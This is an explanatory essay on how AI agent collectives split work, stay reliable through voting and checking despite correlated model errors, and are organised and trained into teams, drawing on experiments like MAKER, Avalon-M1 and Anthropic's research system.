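How players worked within the chains is more informative than the score. One puzzle went through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and nobody found the mistake, which was in a single line of code. Project Euler confirms only the final answer, so it gave players no sign of whether they were getting closer. Some of the shared documents grew so long that a new player could spend all ten minutes reading. Players developed ways to mark which notes were worth reading, and in at least one case they spent several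 turns tidying up and writing down what to do next. One participant remembered making the most progress when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which can be done without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Relay mainly tested handoffs, since everyone could see the whole problem, while a worker in Christiano's tree sees only one piece of it. Mosaic was closer to the tree, but many of its subquestions were routine, and the experimenters learned little from watching people answer them. Ought therefore let "oracles", who had full background information and unlimited budgets, answer those subquestions directly, which saved a lot of labour. But an oracle probably gives better answers than a real tree of hurried workers would, so success with oracles would show that a split can work if the workers at lower levels answer well, but not whether they would.

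Decomposition worked somewhat better when researchers chose the split themselves. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which were too long for the model to read at once. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book, so the training took much less of their time. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of the books they matched the quality of summaries written by people.

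This is a respectable result for 2021, and it fits Simon's picture. The split works because a passage can mostly be understood by itself. But a remark in chapter 2 may not matter until chapter 30, and whoever summarises chapter 2 can't know that. If the first summary omits the remark, nobody working further up the tree can restore it.

### Models that split their own work

In the book experiment, the split was the same every time. A newer approach, described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), lets the model decide how to split the text. It stores a long input outside the model, which can then write code to look through the text, cut out pieces, and call itself on a piece with a question, so the model never has to read everything at once. The paper reports that the model can handle inputs more than ten times longer than its context window, the amount of text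 it can take in at one time.

Across four kinds of long-text task, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, the method had a median advantage of 26% over compaction, which shortens earlier text when the window fills up, and 13% over the coding agent Claude Code, at a comparable cost. Its advantage was 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls, in which a model also acts by writing code and can hand work to further model calls. Since that alternative can delegate too, the way the method handles the long input must explain part of the advantage. A small model, Qwen3-8B, improved by a median of 28% after training for this way of working, and on three of the tasks it came close to GPT-5 working without the method.

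*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) attributes the advantage to how models read. A model that takes in a whole document spreads its attention over too many tokens (the word fragments that models process) and gets worse at combining information from different places. On the long-text benchmark OOLONG, the recursive method still did well at one million tokens, while models that read everything in a single pass did much worse. However, searching a huge document is about the easiest case for decomposition, because the model can usually tell what is in one passage without reading the others.

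Two papers describe designs closer to HCH. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can stop partway through a problem and write out a subproblem. The same model solves the subproblem in a fresh context, where it can make further calls, and returns an answer. The first model then continues from what it had written before the subproblem, with the answer added at the end. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of frames, like a pile of worksheets where the model can read only the top one.

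This keeps each worksheet short, however long the whole computation gets. But the first model receives only the answer, without the approaches the other copy tried and rejected or any indication of how reliable the answer is. Under the definition, the whole computation also fails if even one subproblem never returns an answer. Developers can reduce that risk by setting time limits and by voting on or checking answers, but a check is useful only if the subproblem was well chosen.

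### Can a crowd of beginners invent calculus?

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, challenged Christiano with a harder case. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that makes sense only to someone who understands calculus well.

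Yudkowsky could think of only one way, which was for the workers to carry out, step by step, a program that understands calculus even though none of them do. Christiano had described workers routing messages to one another without any of them understanding the whole, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules to produce Chinese sentences he can't understand.

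De Prony's third section was a bureaucracy of this kind, and it did useful work because mathematicians had written its rules. If nobody has written the rules yet, some worker has to understand the subject well enough to write them, and in Yudkowsky's example no worker lives long enough to gain that understanding.

In the same exchange on MIRI's website, Christiano replied that he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to find and test simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

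Yudkowsky's example no longer fits well, because a language model already knows calculus and most of what is in the textbooks when its "day" starts. His argument still applies to ideas that are missing from the training data and take longer to work out than one worker has. Human science has a milder version of this problem, since every researcher has only one career. Researchers cope by writing better explanations, so that students can learn in a term what took their predecessors decades. A tree of AI workers could do this too, but some of them would have to spend their time writing explanations that don't directly answer anyone's question. The relay players who tidied up the notes did a little of this.

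### Who finds the split?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a different complaint, which he presented as a deliberately one-sided rant. He thinks people are bad at splitting problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees should know it. For example, when a business needs a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. He has seen the same advantage in product designers who can code. He argues that if dividing knowledge between two people were easy, somebody would have solved this long ago and made a lot of money.

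Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets are good ways to split a problem, but he denies that every problem has a good split. A scheme like HCH needs one at every branch of the tree. It is fairly easy to list subgoals that together would solve a problem, but much harder to find subgoals that each involve only a small part of the system. The bicycle maker's planner had a complete list of questions but didn't notice that two of them depended on the same definition of a cargo bike.

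Some of Wentworth's critics answered that companies have problems that copies of one worker wouldn't. Employees want promotions and departments want bigger budgets, whereas copies could all share the same goal. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly did want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He was more convinced by the reply that a company has to teach a complicated way of working to each of its 1,000 employees, while a developer can teach it to one model and then copy the model. This could make it worthwhile to use methods too elaborate for any company to bother with, though someone would still have to invent them.

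*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that AI systems do better if they put more effort into deciding what to do next. Its system separates the workers from a controller, which repeats four steps: it works out what has been established so far, lists possible next jobs, judges which of them is worth the resources it would take, and then writes the instructions for that job and picks the earlier results each worker should see. The comparison system uses the same workers but makes each decision in a single step while looking at the whole history.

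On ProgramBench, where agents have to reconstruct computer programs, the controller with GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of the tests on average. The comparison system passed 63.7%, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0%. With Opus 4.8, the controller's lead over Claude Code was much smaller, at 67.2% to 65.5%. On three other benchmarks, which include writing proofs and solving abstract puzzles, the controller beat the comparison system by about four points on average. Dahal and colleagues allowed both systems the same number of model calls, but the calls could differ in length, so one system may have used more computation. With small budgets, the extra deliberation sometimes made the results worse.

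This answers part of Wentworth's objection. A system doesn't have to find the right split at the start if it can detect that a split isn't working and try another, though the controller can't create a good split where none exists. The improvement is also modest, and the benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result.

### What gets lost at a handoff

People often know things about a project that they can't easily write down, or that they don't realise anyone else will need. This *tacit knowledge* tends to disappear when someone else takes over the work. An engineer in the debate over Wentworth's rant described projects on which about ten people had to keep explaining things to one another until they all understood much of the design. The engineer would end up looking at algorithms, laser specifications and the customer's requirements, despite not being the best person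 for any of them, because sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem is to change the algorithm. The engineer thought that replacing those ten people with 100 who each put in a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

AI workers have an advantage here because, unlike people, they can pass on a complete record of what they read, tried and rejected. The next agent may still misread the record, but much less has to be lost. However, that agent then has to read all of it, which splitting the work was supposed to avoid. Dahal and colleagues compromise by storing every worker's full output and letting the controller choose what to pass on. This works if the controller knows what will matter. In the engineer's example, it would have to guess that the person fixing the laser should see the algorithm.

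Another solution is to split tasks into fewer, larger pieces. Christiano's workers had to be given small tasks because he wanted to train on short examples of human work. An agent that can work for hours can take on a whole subproblem that 15-minute workers would have to divide further. So as agents improve, they need to split tasks less, though they also get better at splitting them.

### Tasks that divide well

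Nobody has shown that every intellectual task can be split into small pieces, and the experiments so far give little reason to believe it. They do suggest that a task is much easier to split when its parts rarely affect one another, as when a model searches the passages of a long document for a fact. Designing the laser system is at the other extreme, because a change to any part can alter the best choice for every other part. Tasks in which each step depends on the previous one are also hard to divide, and teams of agents tend to do worse on them.

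Where parts do affect one another, someone has to be able to say in advance how they will fit together. For the cargo-bike report, one sentence telling both researchers to count only bikes sold to private households would have prevented the mistake. Programmers routinely agree on what a function takes in and gives back, then write the function and the code that calls it separately. Planning this in advance is much harder in research, where people often discover halfway through what they should have asked.

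The parts also need to be checkable one at a time. A relay player who writes a test for prime numbers can try it on 7 and 9 within seconds. But a player who adds one line to a long program that only produces a final answer has no such check, which is how 41 people missed a single bad line.

None of these properties is completely fixed. A collective that discovered something like the method of differences for itself could split many tasks that look indivisible today.

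## Can reliable work be built from unreliable parts?

Splitting a job into many steps gives it many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single unnoticed mistake ruins the result, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. A 1,000-step job succeeds about 0.004% of the time, the same odds that the watchmaker Tempus faced.

Most office work tolerates more mistakes than this, because small ones often don't matter and people catch some of the others later. But long calculations, proofs and computer programs are fairly close to this case, and a collective doing a company's work would need far more than 1,000 steps.

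### Juries

An old remedy is to have several workers do the same step and take the majority answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this helps a jury. If each juror is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 100% as the jury grows. But if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

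Suppose five workers are each wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong, which has probability 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵, or about 0.001%.

| Workers voting on each step | Chance that the majority is wrong | 1,000 steps without an error | 1 million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
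| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | over 99.99% | 99% |

With nine times the work, a process that usually fails within a few hundred steps will usually complete a million.

### What if the vote counter fails too?

In a machine made entirely of unreliable parts, the part that counts the votes is unreliable too. The mathematician von Neumann (1952) addressed this problem in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident that engineers could ignore.

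One of his building blocks is the *majority organ*, a component that takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. If each input is wrong independently with probability η, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When ε is 1% and η is 10%, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another organ reduces the error rate to 1.4%, but more layers can never bring it below 1%, because the last organ itself malfunctions 1% of the time. If organs malfunction more than one time in six, extra layers don't stop errors from building up.

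A recollection on Web of Stories describes an earlier attempt, with von Neumann as a consultant, to build a reliable computer from majority units that were right only slightly more than half the time. A reliable computer can't be built from such units if each has three inputs.

Von Neumann's *multiplexing* scheme avoids depending on a single last organ by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and having many organs do each operation in parallel. "Restoring organs" then mix the wires and take majorities, so that stray errors die out before they accumulate. The output is also a bundle, and it gives a clear answer if a large enough share of its wires agree. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises the result that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

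But the components still have to be fairly good. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Gács (1986) adds that stored information also decays, so a reliable machine has to keep repairing it.

Von Neumann's problem is usually easier for AI collectives, because an ordinary program can count identical answers and almost never miscounts. The problem returns when an AI model has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, since that judgment can itself be wrong.

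### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models working alone usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

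The system, called MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, includes the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, and the program passes both to the next call.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the million-move task would succeed about 35% of the time with a lead of two votes and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues used three. Voting on easy steps ends after three matching answers, so the system collects extra answers only for steps where they disagree.

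The system also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if a program could have repaired it. The researchers had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answers tend to be long and badly formatted. Once answers ran past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers helped more by reducing the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

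The system finished all the moves without an error, although one step took 18 votes. In the published samples from that step, two of the wrong candidates came from reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, which put disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. Both contained the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions. The program therefore counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong votes and can only have helped the right answer.

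The lead in votes needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. Going from a thousand steps to a million costs about 2,000 times as much, because the number of steps grows 1,000-fold and the logarithm doubles. The cost also rises exponentially with the number of moves each call makes, because the whole sequence of moves has to be right for a vote to count.

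### Why Hanoi is a favourable case

A short conventional program can solve the puzzle almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not find one, so they supplied the strategy. The right move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so nobody has to decide what other information to pass to the next step. Each step also has only one right answer, which makes votes easy to count. Because the researchers knew all the right answers in advance, they could measure the error rate on a random sample of steps and choose the model and the number of votes before paying for the full run.

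The bicycle maker's market report from earlier sections has almost none of these advantages. The researchers tried a more general version in which agents also vote on how to split the task. It did well at multiplying large numbers, but that task also has known answers.

Voting took one model through a million moves of Hanoi, but it is much less effective on some other simple puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which two equal blocks of pieces swap places along a row. It too gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves. A different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, made almost no errors on most of these moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, and no number of votes can correct a step like that.

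Pushkin and Abbé had some success letting the model look several moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, which got it to 13 pieces. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a mix of models might have got further.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several components make together, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal them. Suppose half of the 1% error rate in the first example is correlated, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 0.5% of steps. Voting can remove nearly all the other errors but none of these. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then at most 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, however many copies vote. When all the errors were independent, five copies were enough for a 99% chance.

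A shared failure can be partial. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a hidden condition that occasionally changes every worker's error rate at once. More votes still help if the changed rate stays below one half, but if it rises above that, they make the results worse in the cases where the workers are already doing badly.

Babbage's warning about shared tables also applies to language models, since they learn from much of the same text. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions were correct. They estimated the correlation between the underlying judgements, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The median correlation between repeated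 runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs did hardly any better than a single run. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

In a simple model of majority voting, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between members and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If members are right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the committee is wrong 14% of the time. Even an unlimited number of voters would therefore remove less than a third of a single member's 20% error.

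This seems to conflict with the Hanoi result, where Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice on 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. The model could probably make the moves correctly and only slipped occasionally. Voting among copies is good at removing slips like these. It does little about misconceptions, because a model that has learned a false claim will usually repeat it when asked again.

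Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it sounds, since the questions that good models still miss may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But the results do suggest that using better models won't automatically make a group's vote more reliable.

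When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

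Numerical estimates have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If N forecasters are equally accurate and their errors all have correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a formula that also appears in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models can raise that to at most 1.3. For people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five.

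### Can diversity beat numbers?

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much variety among agents helps. It used three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, with two to 16 agents either voting or debating. Agents could differ in their underlying model, their persona (an instruction to act as, for example, a careful logician), or both.

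Adding more identical agents stopped improving scores at about four agents. Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3% by voting, while two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7%. Larger diverse groups reached 76.9%. The researchers explain this by the number of different lines of reasoning in a group's output, which they call "effective channels" and estimate from how similar the texts are. On one benchmark, the estimate was 1.2 for identical agents and only 1.5 for the most diverse groups, so even the diverse groups' output contained a lot of repetition.

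The headline comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, so a developer who picked the best model would do better than that. In an extra test on formal logic, GPT-5 mini scored between 0% and 6% without personas and between 35% and 55% with them. A stronger model probably wasn't that much worse than the small ones, so the standard prompt was probably at fault, and the personas may have helped by changing the prompt, not by adding variety. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models and longer tasks.

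In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a much more famous argument that diversity can beat ability. Their theorem is about problem solvers who search for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver has a way of improving on a given solution but sometimes gets stuck, and in a group, another solver continues from there. Under certain conditions, a random group from a large pool of solvers will almost surely beat a group of the individually best solvers.

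The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has very little to do with diversity. It assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, another in the pool can make progress, so a large enough random group always finds the best solution. The pool is also so large that it contains many copies of the single best solver. The "best" group therefore consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places. Together, these assumptions nearly guarantee the theorem's conclusion that the random group does better.

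*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) sides with Thompson and answers Page's reply to her. It gives counterexamples to the theorem with some of the assumptions removed, and revises the assumptions to prove an opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity.

Thompson's criticism seems right, so the theorem is not a good argument that a random committee will beat a committee of experts. But its strangest assumption, that the experts are clones of one another, is fairly realistic for AI agents, which are often copies of the same model. If a weaker model sometimes succeeds where a strong one gets stuck, adding it to a thousand copies of the strong one could well help more than adding another copy.

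The theorem also assumes that everyone can tell when one solution is better than another. Otherwise, a solver who finds an improvement might not be able to persuade the rest of the group to adopt it.

### Voting and checking

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If it tries 20 times independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one answer is right. But a vote among the 20 answers will probably choose that wrong answer, and more tries will make this more certain. Someone who can recognise a right answer can pick it out if it is there. In the Colombian law test, such a person could have scored 98.4% with the same 15 models that scored 84.3% by voting.

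Voting also works poorly when a problem has many correct answers. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, so a vote would count them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts improved the score on a programming benchmark by only two percentage points. Its method runs the code and uses the results as feedback, which works even if no two programs are alike.

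The best checks don't depend on any model's opinion. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the random redundancy of the Hanoi votes from checks that settle a claim by firm rules, and notes that agents in a debate are sometimes confidently wrong. Formal proofs come closest to the ideal, because a program can verify every step regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The remaining risk is that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

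Software tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the same model writes the program and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the request. Experiments are often slow and expensive, and people can misread the results, but the outcome of a chemical reaction doesn't depend on the models' training data.

An imperfect check can make a long task much more reliable. If each step has a 1% error rate and the check catches 99% of wrong answers, whatever their cause, the error rate falls to 0.01% and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. This assumes that someone eventually finds the right answer whenever the check rejects a wrong one. If every copy of a model keeps making the same mistake, trying again won't help and the work will stop. But it will stop at a known step, where a person or a different model can take over, which is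 much better than finishing with a hidden mistake.

### Work that nobody can check cheaply

Much of what companies and researchers do has no such check. Nobody can quickly test whether a research programme is promising or whether a product will sell in three years. Another AI model can judge the work, but Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake itself.

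Part of the work may still be checkable. In a market report, someone can verify the figures and sources even if the final recommendation is a matter of judgement. For the parts that can't be checked, different evidence is usually more valuable than more voters. One agent could estimate cargo-bike sales from industry statistics and another from dealers' accounts. Any disagreement would show people what to investigate, but agreement would mean little if both agents had read the same article.

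Reviewers can also check a random sample. If they check 100 of a report's 10,000 claims and find three mistakes, roughly 3% of all the claims are probably wrong. They won't know which of the unchecked claims are wrong, but the estimate can help them decide whether to trust the process with more important work.

The number of approvals a decision needs can depend on the cost of a mistake. A company might want every reviewer to approve a new medicine but only one to approve an idea for a cheap trial. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of approvals this way, and allowing for correlated errors, reduced the cost of mistakes by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs.

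When a decision is reversible, the cheapest solution may be to try it on a small scale first. The bicycle maker could sell its new model in one city for a season before building a factory for it.

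## How are AI agents organised into teams?

The copies of a model that voted on moves in the Towers of Hanoi hardly needed organising, because they all got the same question and an ordinary program counted their answers. A team whose members do different jobs has to divide the work, let agents know something about what the others are doing, and combine the results into one product. The table shows six ways to arrange this, which developers often mix.

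| Arrangement | Who divides the work | What agents see of one another | How the results come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The developer, in advance | What the previous stage produced | The last stage finishes the product |
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator, for each request | Workers see their own instructions; the orchestrator sees their reports | The orchestrator merges the reports |
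| Independent attempts | Nobody; each agent does the whole task | Nothing | A vote, a test or a selector picks one |
| Debate | Nobody; each agent answers the whole question | The others' answers and arguments | A vote or a judge, after several rounds |
| Shared workspace | The agents, often with a leader | Common files and messages | The common files become the product |
| Market | Buyers, who offer jobs | Offers and prices | Each buyer assembles what it bought |

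A fixed pipeline is the easiest to build and test, because each stage always gets the same kind of input. It suits jobs that hardly vary, like copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet. But if an early stage makes a mistake, the later stages build on it, and they can't send the work back unless the developer planned for that.

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research projects from 2023, imitated software firms with pipelines. Each gave copies of a language model roles such as executive, architect, programmer and tester, and passed the project from one role to the next until the program was finished. This worked for small programs. But both pipelines fixed the roles and their order in advance, so the team was much the same for a calculator as for a chess game.

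An orchestrator can divide each request differently. The arrangement tends to fail when the orchestrator leaves something out of its instructions, as when the bicycle maker's planner didn't tell two researchers which bikes to count. The orchestrator also has to read every report, which limits how many workers it can usefully have.

Agents that attempt a task independently can't interfere with each other. The difficulty is choosing among their answers. A *selector*, often another copy of the same model, reads all the answers and submits one, so a correct answer helps the team only if the selector recognises it.

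In a debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own. This lets one agent point out a flaw in another's reasoning, which is impossible in a simple vote. But reading each other's answers also makes the agents' mistakes less independent, and a confident wrong argument can persuade agents to abandon a correct answer. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same agreement before it.

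When agents share a workspace, nobody has to predict who will need which information, but the agents can interfere with one another. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, where several instances can change the same code at once. Programmers can give each instance its own copy of the code, or different files to edit, but somebody still has to make the changes work together.

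Programs were dividing up work through markets long before language models. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described the *contract net*, in which one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards the contract. The announcing program needs no list of what the others can do. But an agent that overestimates its own ability will win jobs it can't do, and bids are little help in choosing between copies of one model, because the copies all have the same abilities. Bidding makes more sense between agents that have different owners or run on different models.

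### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic described the orchestrator and workers behind Claude's research feature. When someone asks for a report on cargo bikes, for example, a lead agent makes a plan and starts several search subagents, each with its own instructions and context. They search at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent looks for gaps, starts more searches if needed, and writes the report. A citations subagent then matches the claims with sources before the user gets the result.

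Epoch AI reports that, on Anthropic's internal research test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

The score nearly doubled, but the amount of text nearly quadrupled, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of more computation. Epoch AI agrees that much of the improvement comes from the extra tokens, but argues that a single agent couldn't have used them well because models still have trouble with very long contexts. If that is right, the team's main advantage was that each agent had to keep only its own share of the text in context.

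Anthropic wrote much of the team's organisation into the prompt by hand, including the roles and how many subagents to start for a given kind of question.

### Should agents split the work at all?

In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In its imagined example, two subagents are building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it or move properly. Both have misunderstood the task, and another agent has to combine their work.

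Cognition's explanation is that every action involves unwritten decisions about things like style or what a word in the request means. Agents that can't see each other's work make these decisions differently. Cognition advised letting one agent do the whole job with the full history in view, and having a model compress the history if it gets too long.

The agents' different tasks explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's subagents only read, and two agents can read the same web page without harm, whereas Cognition's agents were writing code that had to fit together. But agents that only read can also produce results that don't fit together, as the two cargo-bike researchers did.

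### From written rules to training

Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would gradually stop organising agents by hand, and that within a year or two companies would train models to start other agents and coordinate with them. It compared rigid team prompts with phrases like "let's think step by step", which users added to their questions until better training made them unnecessary. It also argued that an agent in the middle of a task has more information about how to divide it than a developer writing the rules beforehand.

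That reasoning depends on enough tasks dividing well. Epoch AI calls the share of such tasks an open problem, but believes that most economically relevant work divides well.

The forecast has held up well so far. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers withdraws an earlier prediction that people would have to build teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, and now thinks AI can learn to organise work.

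AI models apparently did not learn to work together easily. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 that companies had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone. According to Understanding AI's summary, messages from other agents distracted these models, and they seemed to prefer working alone. Brown attributes the change since then mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, but he didn't give details of the training.

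A group of agents might drift towards separate work during training because reading messages takes effort, and an agent that can finish the task just as well without them gets no extra reward for reading them. A developer who wants cooperation has to create situations in which cooperating earns more reward than working alone.

### Training a team on one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) publishes the recipe that the company General Reasoning used to train Avalon-M1-Mini, a mid-sized open model, to work as a small organisation with a "CEO" and up to eight helpers. The CEO and helpers are all copies of the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since they started.

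The CEO first plans how many helpers to hire, writes a role for each, and decides which tools they get. It can also hire and fire helpers later. The agents share files and a message board with topic channels, and each can choose to receive every post in a channel, short previews, or nothing. Any agent can also read the full record of what another has done. Messages wait until the recipient has finished its current step.

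For most tasks, 16 teams attempt the same job during training. A team's reward is the total its members earn, for example by passing software tests or making a profit in simulated trading. The training method compares this total with the other teams' totals, then makes everything that agents in the better teams wrote more likely and everything that agents in the worse teams wrote less likely.

The method doesn't work out how much each agent contributed, so an idle agent on a winning team is reinforced as much as the one that solved the problem. Zarov and colleagues note that the developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, trained only the orchestrator and left its workers unchanged, partly because credit was so hard to assign. But over many teams and tasks, useful behaviour should appear more often in winning teams than in losing ones, while useless behaviour should appear about equally often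 in both. That difference was enough to improve the model in this case. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 tests it hadn't trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, counting runs with and without helpers.

A shared reward still gives a team no reason to work in parallel if one agent could earn just as much by working longer. The researchers therefore set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They mostly chose tasks where partial progress counts, so a team that gets more done before the deadline earns more. They also gave each run a set number of places for helpers and reduced the reward for each place the CEO left empty. Because of this penalty, the number of helpers the CEO hired is not evidence that they were worth having.

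### Better answers or faster ones?

With a budget of eight helpers, the trained model beat its single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. To find out where the gain came from, Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked alone and a selector chose one answer.

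| Type of task | One agent | Team with up to eight helpers | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding obscure facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On professional work, where agents can divide a job and combine the parts, the team clearly does best. Separate attempts are best for finding obscure facts, probably because at least one of eight searches often succeeds and a selector can identify it. On the command-line tasks, the team does worse than one agent.

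On the benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, a single agent that thought for longer got about four fifths of the gain, so most of the improvement came from using more computation. The team averaged less than a point more than the eight separate attempts on the 14 benchmarks where the researchers ran all the methods.

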